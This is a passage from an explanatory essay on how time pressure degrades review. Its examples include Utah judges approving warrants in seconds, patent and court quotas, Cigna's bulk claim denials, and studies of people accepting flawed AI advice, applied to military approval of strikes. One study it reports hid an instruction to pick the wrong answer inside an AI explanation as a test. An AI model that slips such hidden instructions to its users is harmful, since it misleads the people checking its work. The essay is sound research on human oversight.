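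To allow for this, the researchers used a language model to pick out the factual part of each affidavit. The median length of that part was 465 words, which an ordinary reader can read in just under two minutes, leaving almost a minute of the median approval time for the decision. On this more generous reading, the typical three-minute approval is no longer suspicious. This conclusion still holds although the true median length is probably somewhat higher, since the model tended to miss relevant facts rather than include irrelevant text.

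After leaving out drink-driving cases and resubmissions, the researchers had 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within a minute. These files were about as long as the rest, with a median of 438 words of facts, and the median review lasted 43 seconds. That is about 610 words a minute, which is scanning speed, with no time for anything else. A judge working that fast might notice a paragraph about an informant, but it takes longer to notice that the informant's story doesn't support a search of the whole house. The reading research cited in the study also shows that comprehension falls as speed rises, even when people are only trying to skim.

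Judges who stop reading as soon as the facts look sufficient can also miss later facts that undermine the earlier ones. A warrant often covers several places or items, and each needs its own justification. If an affidavit gives excellent grounds for searching a suspect's bedroom but none for searching his flatmate's phone, a judge who stops reading after the part about the bedroom will approve both searches.

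### Longer files got little more time

If judges read the affidavits, longer ones should take longer to review. Across the approved warrants, the correlation between an affidavit's length and the time a judge spent on it was only 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Counting only the factual words made no difference. Professor de Figueiredo said in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* that the weak correlation suggests a perfunctory reading.

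That goes a little too far. The researchers also ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of length while holding constant factors such as the type of crime, the district, the time of day and the judge's background. It found that every ten extra words added about a second. The two results are compatible because the regression estimates how much extra time a longer file gets on average, while the correlation measures how closely individual times follow length. The correlation drops when some judges are much faster than others or when someone leaves a short file open during a break.

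Ten words a second is 600 words a minute, so judges on average gave the additional text in longer affidavits about as much time as it takes to scan it. This fits a judge who looks over the whole document for problems, not one who reads the additional evidence closely.

Adding material to the file may do little to improve a review. In Utah, judges spent only one more minute for every 600 additional words.

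### The judges' explanations

Judges have given several reasons why a quick approval may be a proper one, and the study tested most of them.

Applications for a suspected drunk driver's blood are short and formulaic, and they are urgent because the alcohol is leaving the driver's body. Judges approved them in a median of 1 minute 58 seconds. Excluding these applications raised the overall median only to 3 minutes 11 seconds.

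A judge who refused an application for one defect can check only the correction when it is resubmitted, so some approvals may be quick. Counting only first submissions raised the median approval time by three seconds.

Judge Todd Shaughnessy told The Salt Lake Tribune that officers may submit as many as 70 affidavits about one crime scene, with a sentence or two changed in each, and that he goes straight to the new part. This is sensible and must explain some of the fastest approvals. But when the researchers removed every affidavit that closely resembled another, the median review time fell slightly, to about 2 minutes 40 seconds. The removed affidavits tended to be longer than the rest.

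Shaughnessy also pointed out that a judge may already have discussed the case with the officer by telephone, which the log cannot show. The researchers understood from conversations with judges that such contact is fairly rare, but this is weaker evidence than a record of calls would be.

Any of these explanations might excuse a particular 20-second approval, but none of them changes the typical time by much. One should therefore ask about the circumstances, such as whether there had been a phone call, before drawing a conclusion from an individual time.

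The remaining explanation is expertise: judges with years of practice know where an affidavit's weak points are and find them quickly. The data are compatible with this, since each additional year on the bench was associated with reviews about 13 seconds shorter. But judges who had merely grown used to approving requests would also speed up. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing whether the fast judges' decisions were right.

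### Were the quick approvals wrong?

Michael Drechsel, an assistant state court administrator in Utah, told The Salt Lake Tribune that critics should instead look at whether judges approve warrants without probable cause, the legal standard for a search. He said the courts had seen no evidence of this. Probable cause is a low standard, and officers know roughly what judges want and have good reason not to submit hopeless applications. An approval rate of 98 percent could therefore reflect good applications.

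One of the newspaper's examples partly supports him. An officer wanted to enter a suspected drug house. Over three days he had stopped three cars leaving it, and every driver was carrying methamphetamine or heroin. His affidavit ran to six pages, and the judge approved it in 27 seconds. The decision was very likely correct. Steven Burton, of the Utah Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, objects that judges who don't read carefully are getting it right by chance. His objection matters little in this case, but judges with the same habits will also approve the next six-page affidavit, which may have a gap in its evidence.

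De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen approved warrants to look for such gaps. They had expected most to be justified, and found several that had little or no basis. In one, officers had found a stolen gun under a car seat and asked for DNA from the two people in the car, without saying what the DNA was for. In another, the evidence pointed to one person's internet account, but the warrant covered everyone living at the address. Many others met the legal standard but lacked an address or were written so badly that they were hard to follow.

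They then read 40 of the warrants that judges had approved within a minute. In one, the officer had filled in the form wrongly, and the judge approved it after 39 seconds without correcting it. The warrant named no owner or place and authorised police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector", which on its face could have been anyone's. The error probably did no harm, but only because the officer knew whose phone he meant. An equally vague description of a door would be more serious, because police could enter the wrong home.

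The readings show that faulty warrants get through, but they cannot show how much of this is due to speed. The researchers did not publish separate error rates for fast and slow approvals, and samples of this size would have allowed only a rough comparison. They also could not read the applications that judges had refused, because the state does not keep them for long. As a result, nobody can tell whether judges refused applications because the raids were dangerous or because signatures were missing.

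A judge may also never learn of a mistake. Courts answer critics by saying that a defendant can challenge a warrant later. Judge James Blanch told The Salt Lake Tribune that he had seen two such challenges in six years. Burton replied that people whose homes the police search without finding anything are never charged, so they have no trial at which to challenge the warrant.

### Who reviews matters more than how many cases arrive

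Some judges were far quicker than others. About half had a median of three minutes or less, twenty had a median of two minutes or less, and a few took around one minute. In the most extreme cases, one judge took nine or ten times as long as the fastest colleague in the same district. Approval rates ranged from nearly 100 percent to below 80 percent. Máximo Langer, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, is persuaded by its argument that a judge who never refuses is probably not doing the job, given that most colleagues refuse at least 4 or 5 percent.

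Judges take turns on call, so over time colleagues in a district should receive a similar mix of cases. But the mix is not perfectly even, because several officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application back until a more favourable judge came on duty. If that is common, the least demanding judges get the weakest applications, and a court's average refusal rate is a poor guide to the review a doubtful application will get.

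Workload is the obvious explanation for short reviews, and Utah's judges have too much work. KSL's *Judge resigns, says workload for Utah courts is 'not sustainable'* reported that one of them resigned in July 2026 after less than two years, writing that many judges carry well over a thousand cases and that the workload was "not sustainable". A judge on call for warrants also handles arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions at any hour. Blanch said he changed his ringtone to something like an air-raid siren for his week on call so he wouldn't sleep through a request.

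But the number of warrants does not seem to explain the short reviews. The study's figures work out to about 15 applications a day in the district around Salt Lake City and two a day in the rural First District. Each district usually has one judge on call. If the number of warrants determined review time, the rural judges should have taken much longer over each case, but the median approval time in both districts was around 2 minutes 50 seconds. Other duties may have kept the rural judges just as busy. Judges may also have come to think that a warrant takes three minutes, in which case giving them fewer warrants would not by itself make them read more. The researchers doubt that a compulsory timer would help, since it could delay the officer without making the judge read.

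Judges also seem unaware of how quickly they review cases. Blanch estimated that he usually spent five to ten minutes on a review. He may well have, but few of his colleagues did. The researchers report that judges were shocked to hear that any review took less than a minute. Approvers' own estimates are therefore no substitute for logged times. The researchers suggest showing judges their own times and having colleagues conduct random audits. Libertas, a Utah think tank, and the defence lawyers' association have proposed that judges mark or write down the passage that convinced them, which would at least show that they had found such a passage.

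### Alerts that send armed police

Reviewing a warrant is slow compared with reviewing the alerts that some police forces now receive from machines. Gunshot-detection systems such as ShotSpotter use microphones to detect bangs, and a reviewer listens to the recording before officers set out. London's police use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of people in the street with pictures of wanted people, and an operator looks at the two pictures before anyone makes a stop. Other software searches camera footage for weapons. In October 2025, one such system at a school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a snack bag for a gun.

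The Utah times can't be applied to these reviews. A reviewer may need only seconds to look at a picture of a snack bag, and a three-minute delay could lead to deaths if the gun is real. The reading-speed test can be adapted to sound and video recordings, though, because a recording has a length just as an affidavit has a word count. A reviewer who confirms a ten-second recording as gunfire four seconds after opening it has not heard all of it. The test does not work for two photographs of a face, which anyone can take in at a glance whether or not they are paying attention, so a log of times is much less informative about a facial-recognition operator than about a judge.

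The urgency also differs from that of a warrant. A judge's review usually ends once the warrant is approved, but after an alert sends a patrol car, the reviewer can replay the recording or check the next camera during the minutes the officers spend driving. This only helps if the reviewer can reach the officers before they arrive, and if the officers will accept that what the reviewer confirmed as a gun is actually a bag of crisps.

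It is hard to tell whether a reviewer judged an alert correctly. When officers find nothing at the scene, the alert may still have been real, because a gunman can leave and cartridge cases can be hard to find in the dark. Rejected alerts are even harder to check, since no officer goes to look. Unless the operator keeps the recordings, nobody can later check whether a reviewer dismissed a firework or a shooting, and the record will have the same gap as Utah's, where the refused applications are gone.

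## What quotas and short deadlines do to decisions

The Utah logs can't show whether a lack of time causes mistakes, because the judges chose how long to spend on each case and presumably spent less on the easy ones. A study that tests this needs reviewers whose available time changes while their cases stay much the same. The closest studies are of patent examiners, radiologists and judges.

### Patent examiners who lose hours when promoted

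Each time the US Patent Office promotes an examiner, it expects them to finish applications faster. An examiner spends an average of 19 hours reading an application, searching for earlier inventions and deciding whether the new one deserves a patent. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) used 1.4 million applications to follow about 9,000 examiners through their promotions. The table shows the hours allowed in a simple and a complex field, and how much the share of applications granted rose above its level at GS-7, the lowest pay grade in the study.

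| Pay grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, artificial intelligence | Rise in share granted (points) | Rise after allowing for years of experience (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, may sign first responses alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
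| GS-14, may sign everything alone | 10.2 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Easier cases probably don't explain the rise, because supervisors assign applications within each technical field largely at random. The study also compares each examiner with their own earlier record, so the rise doesn't simply reflect lenient examiners being promoted more often.

Promotions can change other things besides the time examiners have. At the last two steps, senior colleagues also check less of their work, which could make them more lenient. But the share of applications they granted also rose between GS-11 and GS-13, where supervision stayed the same. The share also jumped when examiners reached GS-14 and then fell slightly over the following years, so they did not just become laxer with age.

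It is harder to show that the extra patents were mistakes. After promotion, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and rejected fewer applications for obviousness. Obviousness rejections take the longest because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents to show that the invention was an obvious next step. The patents they granted were also less likely to be renewed by their owners or cited in later patents. This may be because hurried examiners miss reasons to reject, but borderline patents would tend to be less valuable even if valid. So Frakes and Wasserman have to assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

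This result is a better guide to the direction of the effect on decisions about force than to its size, because patent examiners work for hours on each case and no machine tells them what to decide. Still, halving their generous time allowance changed their decisions, so an organisation can't assume that experienced staff will make the same decisions with less time.

### Radiologists at double speed

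In a hospital experiment, five radiologists each read 12 randomly assigned CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and another 12, of similar difficulty, at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed, with four of the five doing worse at the faster speed.

This is the clearest evidence that haste itself causes mistakes, but it comes from very few people. Even if the 120 readings were independent, the true increase could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points. *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes*, in Radiology Business, reports Muroff and Berlin's objection that many studies of this question include enough radiologists and scans for a pilot but too few to support a claim about the whole profession.

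A two-year study at a London teaching hospital seems to contradict this. It found that speed contributed less to errors than other human and technical factors, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors* (2020). Both findings could be right. In everyday work, a radiologist may be fast because of skill or because the scan is simple, whereas the experiment made the same people go faster than they wanted to. A quota also forces speed on an approver who would otherwise have kept reading.

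The closest military equivalent to these radiologists is an analyst searching drone video for people nobody has mentioned. An approver who starts from a machine's recommendation is in a somewhat different position, because the machine may already have found what a hurried person would miss. But if the machine has missed something, a hurried approver is less likely to notice.

### Judges who want to stay off a list

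US federal judges have life tenure and fixed salaries, so nobody can pay them to work faster. But twice a year the courts publish a list of judges with motions (requests for a ruling) that have been waiting for more than six months. Suja Thomas, who reviewed a draft study of the list for Jotwell, notes that a judge had 214 days to decide a motion filed on 29 August 2011 before it appeared on a list, but 397 days for one filed on 31 August. A two-day difference in filing should have little to do with which side deserves to win, so comparing motions filed just before and just after the cut-off is close to an experiment.

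In *The Six-Month List and the Unintended Consequences of Judicial Accountability*, De Figueiredo, Lahav and Siegelman found that judges decide many more motions in the week before the list comes out. The list shortens the average time to decide a motion by 10 to 30 days, and they report "suggestive evidence" of more errors. In the draft that Thomas reviewed, cases closed in list weeks were 40 percent more likely to come back from an appeal court for another decision. This figure is weaker evidence than a comparison of filing dates, because judges choose which cases to close in those weeks.

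Petkun, a legal scholar and economist, at first seemed to disagree. His 2021 draft, based on nearly 500,000 motions, found "only mixed evidence" that the list affected quality. But the published version, *Non-Monetary Incentives and Bureaucratic Performance* (2026), reports that judges decided the most exposed motions about 14 percent faster and that appeal courts reversed those decisions more often. The two studies now largely agree, though the effect on quality is modest and uncertain. The appendix to a 2025 version, *Social Sanctions & Bureaucratic Performance*, estimates that six more months raised the share of decisions upheld on appeal by about three to four percentage points. In some analyses, such as those using only motions filed within a week or two of the cut-off, the difference could be due to chance.

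Petkun found no clear change in how often judges granted motions. Hurried judges seem to have made more mistakes without favouring either outcome, whereas hurried patent examiners were more likely to approve applications. One likely reason is that a judge usually has to work out and explain the decision either way, while a patent examiner has to justify only a rejection.

Croatia sets quotas for its judges. A municipal civil judge has to earn points equivalent to about 165 standard cases a year. Court presidents check progress every month, and a judge who repeatedly falls below 80 percent of the target can lose the job. Chen and Nagarathinam, in *Deadlines, Judicial Decisions, and Firm Outcomes*, examined 4.1 million lawsuits decided between 2010 and 2016. On the last day of a typical month, courts closed about twice as many cases as on an average day. Late-month rulings came sooner after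 the final hearing, and parties appealed them about 9 percent more often (roughly 4.7 percent of cases instead of 4.3 percent).

Chen and Nagarathinam argue that judges who need to fill a quota would pick easy cases, which people appeal less, so the true effect of haste may be larger than measured. That is plausible, but an appeal doesn't prove that the judge was wrong, and the judges still chose which cases to close. For anyone designing a review, it is more useful to know that the month-end rush happened even though Croatia also marks judges down when higher courts overturn their rulings. A missed quota shows up within weeks, while the reversal rate covers several years.

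These courts work over months, and a losing party can appeal, whereas the target of a strike cannot. But the pattern is easy to look for in a military log. If approvals cluster before a commander's briefing or the end of a shift, the deadline is probably influencing the decisions.

### How a quota on cases rewards approval

The Patent Office's credit system shows why a quota can favour one answer without anyone intending it. As Frakes and Wasserman describe it, an examiner can earn at most two credits per application and has a target to meet every two weeks. A rejection earns no more credit than a grant. But the law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who doesn't state a reason for rejecting it must grant it. Finding a reason, writing it up and answering the applicant's arguments all take time. An examiner who is behind on credits can save time by searching less,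 which makes a grant more likely.

The law of war contains no such presumption in favour of a strike. A review system can create one in practice, though, as follows:

1. The software delivers a recommendation with the supporting reasons already attached. Approving it may take one click.
2. To refuse, the approver has to find a problem, which usually means reading beyond the summary. Then they have to explain the problem to a commander or to the analyst who prepared the case.
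3. The quota counts an approval and a refusal as one case each.
4. An approver who falls behind can catch up only by cutting the work that the system doesn't enforce. This is mostly the extra reading that leads to refusals.
5. The supervisor sees a missed quota at the end of the shift. A wrong approval may come to light months later or never.

Suppose approving a case takes three minutes and refusing one takes seven, which is close to the median times of Utah's judges. In an hour, an approver can handle 12 cases and refuse six of them, or handle 16 and refuse three. Approving 20 cases takes the whole hour, so if a supervisor raises the hourly quota from 16 to 20, the approver can refuse a case only by missing the quota or rushing the others, even though the supervisor hasn't told anyone to approve more.

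A quota on targets is worse than a quota on cases reviewed, because refusals don't count toward a quota on targets. The Israeli officers whose superiors demanded more targets described this kind of pressure.

### When the quick answer is no

Time pressure favours whichever answer takes less work, whether that is approval or refusal. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large American health insurer, had a system called PxDx that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken her 1,000 hours at one minute per claim.

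The average may overstate the attention each claim received. A former Cigna doctor quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* said that it took ten seconds to submit 50 claims at a time. If so, nobody looked at the individual claims in those batches.

Cigna disputes this account. In court it called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the plaintiffs in the lawsuits that followed misunderstood how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The Hospitalist reported that Cigna says it uses technology to verify coding. In its formal answer to one lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". These replies are about the software and don't explain how a doctor could review a claim in about a second.

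The courts have not yet decided whether the reviews were lawful. In their statement in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the customers in that lawsuit accuse Cigna of denying thousands of claims "without meaningful medical review". In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed their claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, but let other parts of the case go ahead (Bloomberg Law, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). One more plaintiff dropped out on 12 August 2026, leaving two (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Later that month, the parties asked for more time in another *Joint Stipulation*, and the court still had to decide whether the two can sue on behalf of other customers.

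It is also unclear how many of the PxDx denials were wrong. ProPublica reported that the chair of a congressional committee had pointed out that about 80 percent of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans end in the patient's favour. But that figure comes from a different programme, and patients there appeal only about one denial in five, presumably those they have the best chance of winning.

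The case shows a risk in an obvious remedy for rushed approvals of force, which is to make refusal the easy option. An organisation could let approvers refuse with one click and ask for written reasons only when they approve. Rushed approvers would then probably refuse some sound recommendations. For a planned target, a wrong refusal is usually less harmful than a wrong approval, because the analysts can return with better evidence. But refusing could be the deadly mistake if the target is a rocket crew about to fire.

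### When experts can decide quickly

Research on people who make life-and-death decisions in seconds gives the best reason to doubt that short reviews are bad. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders and found that they rarely compared options. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of an action that had worked before, imagined carrying it out, and acted if they expected it to work. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making. The decisions were often good, and waiting would have let the fire spread.

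If approvers are like these commanders, a veteran may decide better in 20 seconds than a novice does in 20 minutes. Making the veteran read the whole file would then add delay, which can get people killed in a fight, without improving the decision.

But Klein doesn't claim that every experienced person has this ability. In a 2009 paper, he and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist best known for studying errors of intuition, agreed that it depends on two conditions. The situations must be regular enough that the same signs usually mean the same thing, and the person must have had the chance to learn those signs, with prompt and clear feedback on whether each judgment was right. Feeling confident is not evidence that either condition holds.

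Some tasks in the approval of force meet both conditions reasonably well. A rocket launcher looks much the same from one video to the next, and an analyst can often find out later whether they identified it correctly. An experienced analyst who recognizes one in two seconds can probably be trusted on that identification.

Deciding from phone records and contacts whether a man belongs to an armed group is different. Members change phones and habits to avoid detection, so a sign that was reliable last month may not be reliable now. The queue changes whenever someone lowers the software's cut-off score. Feedback can also be poor, as in Gaza, where officers often didn't learn whom a strike had killed.

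A fire commander also sees the fire directly, while an approver may see only what the software and the analysts have selected. After a thousand cases, the approver will be good at recognising a strong summary, but a wrong recommendation can also have a strong summary.

The patent examiners had years of experience too, and they still granted more applications when they had less time to review them. This doesn't contradict Klein, because examiners seldom get quick, clear feedback when they grant a patent by mistake. An armed force that relies on its veterans' fast judgment should therefore be able to say, for each kind of case, how often they found out whether they had been right. They may well never find out whether a refusal was right, as with rejected police alerts.

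## Whether approvers use extra evidence when time is short

An organisation that can't give its approvers more time can still give them more evidence. This improves a review only if the approver opens the evidence, understands it, and makes a better decision because of it. Any of these steps can fail. The commander in the Airwars story might never open the text message about a launch. He might open it without realising that nobody who speaks the dialect had read it, or realise this and order the strike anyway. Extra evidence can also make a decision worse, if it persuades an approver to dismiss doubts that were justified.

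Researchers have mostly studied these steps with online volunteers, who use a machine's advice to decide about students, rumours or imaginary patients.

### Who opens the evidence

People rarely check the sources behind an AI system's answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users of several chat systems hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time. ChatGPT's users checked most, hovering about 22 percent of the time and clicking about 12 percent. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people were given an AI assistant to answer questions about videos. With short videos, they asked the assistant and then checked its answer against the video in 7.9 percent of cases when the assistant was helpful, and in 15.7 percent when it was deceptive. Some people evidently became suspicious of implausible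 answers.

People open far more of the evidence when it is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to judge eight claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI system gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty, and two evidence documents were one click away. Participants had up to five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. Sixty-four percent opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

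The five-minute limit probably didn't put many participants under pressure. The session took half an hour on average, including the instructions and a questionnaire, so the average participant spent less than four minutes on each claim. The researchers had added the limit partly because people in early trials read the evidence and ignored the AI. The 64 percent figure therefore describes what people do with two documents and enough time to read them. An approver with four minutes and a 6,000-word file doesn't have enough time to read it, and in Utah judges' review times were barely related to the length of the affidavit.

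Giving people a written explanation also reduced how much of the evidence they opened. In the group that saw only the verdict and the certainty score, 83 percent opened everything, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that also got a written explanation. A participant in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a study of how people check AI answers, gave a likely reason for not verifying one: "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". An approver who reads a good summary may reason the same way. That saves time if the summary is complete, but the approver can't know whether it is without opening the file.

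### A few seconds on the explanation

People may open a document without reading it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 online participants to predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants looked at a table of grades and background data, gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. Most also saw an explanation of which data had influenced the suggestion. The study set no time limit.

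Participants spent a median of 5.9 seconds on their final answer. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. As a test, the researchers also hid in one explanation an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87 percent missed the instruction.

The result is somewhat less bad than it sounds. Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had hidden the test too well. It came in the easiest case, and the AI's suggestion matched everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read further. People who answered within two seconds were also right at least as often as those who took longer, probably because they answered easy cases quickly.

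It is dangerous for an approver to skip an explanation because the recommendation matches what they already believe. Suppose an approver believes that a town is full of fighters, and the software recommends a strike there. If both are wrong about the town, the recommendation will still look right to the approver, who then has little reason to read the explanation. A review process that relies on approvers to investigate when something looks odd won't catch this error.

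### Does it improve the decision?

In the student experiment, participants gave the right answer 65.5 percent of the time on their own and 72.3 percent after seeing the AI's suggestion. The AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, so the human check added nothing to overall accuracy. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent if it was wrong, which suggests they had only a limited ability to tell good advice from bad.

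The explanations don't seem to have helped people tell when the AI was right. Among people with no experience of AI, a written explanation persuaded 77 percent to switch when the AI was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on the AI, largely when its prediction was wrong, and that accuracy did not meaningfully change. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even specialists trusted wrong AI answers too much when helpful-looking diagrams came with them.

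The fact-checkers did better at telling good advice from bad. They used the AI's verdict 73 percent of the time when it was correct and 36 percent of the time when it was wrong. Participants reported using the evidence more than anything else on the screen, but every group could open it, so the experiment can't show how often people would have accepted wrong verdicts without it. The people who trusted the AI less also used the evidence more. Reading it may have made them sceptical, or they may have read it because they already were. An experiment would have to withhold the evidence from some participants to settle this.

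### The same advice with less time

Other experiments keep the advice the same and change the time. Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, had 47 online workers predict whether school pupils would pass a class. The workers first practised on 15 cases with known outcomes. They then had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and couldn't move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction that the workers should have been able to make themselves. The workers rejected this wrong advice 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25.

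The extra 15 seconds helped even though people got no extra evidence, but the gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 percentage points, given the study's margin of error. In the other 28 cases, people disagreed with the AI only about 10 percent of the time, however long they had. Extra time seems to help mainly when reviewers know enough to form a different view.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues asked online volunteers to prescribe medicine to sick aliens using logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent, and a wrong one 20 percent. To create time pressure, the researchers used a clock for the whole shift and a 60-second timer for each patient, which people could overrun. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between shifts with and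 without timers. In the second, 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with timers or without.

The table shows how often people accepted bad advice in these experiments. For the alien patients, bad advice includes the second-best medicine.

| Experiment | When people saw the advice | Bad advice accepted, more time | Bad advice accepted, less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rastogi and colleagues, 25 or 10 seconds | With the case | 33% | 52% |
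| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment | With the case | 51% | 56% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment | After their own first answer | 37% | 42% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | With the case | 41% | 59% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | After their own first answer | 36% | 44% |

All five differences are in the same direction, but some are less certain than others. The rise from 51 to 56 percent when people saw the advice with the case could easily be chance, while the rise from 41 to 59 percent probably isn't. One likely reason for the weaker result is that once people in the first experiment had worked a shift with timers, they kept hurrying after the timers were gone. If approvers do the same, a rushed night could shorten reviews on the quiet shift that follows, though the experiment lasted minutes and didn't test whether the effect lasts for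 days.

The timers hardly changed the average score of people who saw the advice with the case. In the second experiment, it fell from 77 to 74 percent, while the score of people with no advice fell from 66 to 51 percent. For a business that wants many fairly good decisions, the AI was a success. But an approver's job is to catch bad recommendations, and people under time pressure caught fewer of them. An organisation that measures only the overall accuracy of its people and software could miss this.

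### Pathologists with ten seconds

The newest of these experiments, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), tested 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

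The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0, meaning that a pathologist ignored the AI, to 1, meaning that they adopted its estimate. The countdown raised average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54, but it did not make pathologists abandon right answers more often. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the level that one kind of genetic test requires. Pathologists who had been right on their own followed the AI to the wrong side in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

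In those cases the timed estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 for the untimed ones. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes errors larger. With 19 cases in each group and widely scattered errors, the difference could well be chance. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI, since people don't always give the same estimate when they see an image twice, and no group did the second round without the AI's help.

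In the study, the AI brought the pathologists' estimates closer to the truth on average. But at the 25 percent cutoff, it led them from right to wrong 38 times and from wrong to right only 29 times. Approving force is also a yes-or-no decision, so advice that improves an approver's overall understanding of a case can still lead them to the wrong decision.

### Where the results conflict

*Offloading Score* (2026), a study of programmers using AI tools, calls the evidence that time pressure increases reliance "robust", but Rosbach and colleagues call earlier findings mixed. "Mixed" seems more accurate, particularly because the evidence described as robust includes the alien experiments, one of which found no significant rise in reliance.

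Much of the conflict may come from whether people judge for themselves before they see the machine's advice. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and others in which participants answered on their own, then saw the AI's advice and could revise. Giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on the AI less. In two experiments with luggage X-rays, cutting the viewing time from 9 to 4.5 seconds made decisions worse when the machine's advice came first, but not when it came after people had inspected the image themselves.

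A simple explanation is that people in a hurry tend to keep the answer they started with, whether it was the machine's or their own. This doesn't explain why participants in the alien-doctor experiment who answered first also accepted slightly more bad advice under time pressure. But people approving force nearly always see the recommendation first, so the experiments in which advice comes first are more relevant.

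In a simulated search for targets with a drone, people under time pressure relied more on an automated aid, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues simulated the planning of missile strikes and found that planners used automation more often when time was short, but did not clearly change how they solved the problem.

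Making people care more may not make up for a lack of time. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants who stood to lose money spent 40 percent longer on their first answer and 10 percent longer considering the AI's advice, but their accuracy fell.

### Can volunteers stand in for officers?

Online volunteers get a small payment, have a few minutes of training and will never meet the people they decide about. An officer knows the weapons and the area, may have to answer for a death, and has a commander waiting. The six seconds spent on an explanation in the student experiment and the 59 percent of bad recommendations accepted in the alien experiment are therefore not reliable estimates for officers.

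The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over. The pathologists relied more on the AI under a countdown despite their long careers. Each step up in experience, roughly five years, went with a drop in reliance of 0.06, about as much as the countdown added. Patent examiners doing their real job also became less thorough when they had less time.

Officers' training and the seriousness of the decision suggest that they would do better than the volunteers, but other differences suggest that they would do worse. The AI in these experiments was wrong in about a quarter of the student cases and half of the fact-checking ones, which is often enough for an alert person to notice. If real recommendations are wrong less often, an approver may go weeks without seeing an obvious mistake and stop looking for one. The volunteers also had no superior who wanted more targets. An armed force that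 wants to know how its own approvers behave will have to test them.

### Messages that arrived and got lost

A 2010 attack in Afghanistan shows that people can overlook evidence even when they don't have to open it. In February of that year, US helicopters attacked a convoy in Uruzgan province and killed as many as 23 civilians. Military investigators found that the crew of a Predator drone, who had been watching the vehicles from a base in Nevada, had failed to pass on crucial information about who was in them. Air Force and Army officials later told The New York Times that information overload was an underlying cause. The crew had to watch the drone's video while exchanging dozens of instant messages and radio calls with analysts and troops on the ground. Reports that the group included children were available, but the crew did not pay enough attention to them.

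The most important fact had reached people who could have acted on it, and another video feed or another dozen messages would have made it harder to notice. Overload was probably not the only cause, since the crew was also under intense pressure to protect American soldiers nearby. The crew did not have the final say over the strike, and no machine had recommended it.

### The case for a file that few people read

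If approvers read little of the evidence, an organisation might be tempted to stop supplying it. There are three good arguments against that.

An approver who has doubts can look for more evidence. People in the student experiment took about twice as long when the AI disagreed with them, and people checked answers about short videos twice as often when the answers were deceptive. But checking takes time, and the approver first needs a reason to doubt. An approver with four minutes and a searchable file can look up who translated a message. The right to look is of little use to an approver who has 20 seconds, or who has to find the same fact somewhere in 6,000 unsorted words. For a planned target, the approver can get more time by sending the case back.

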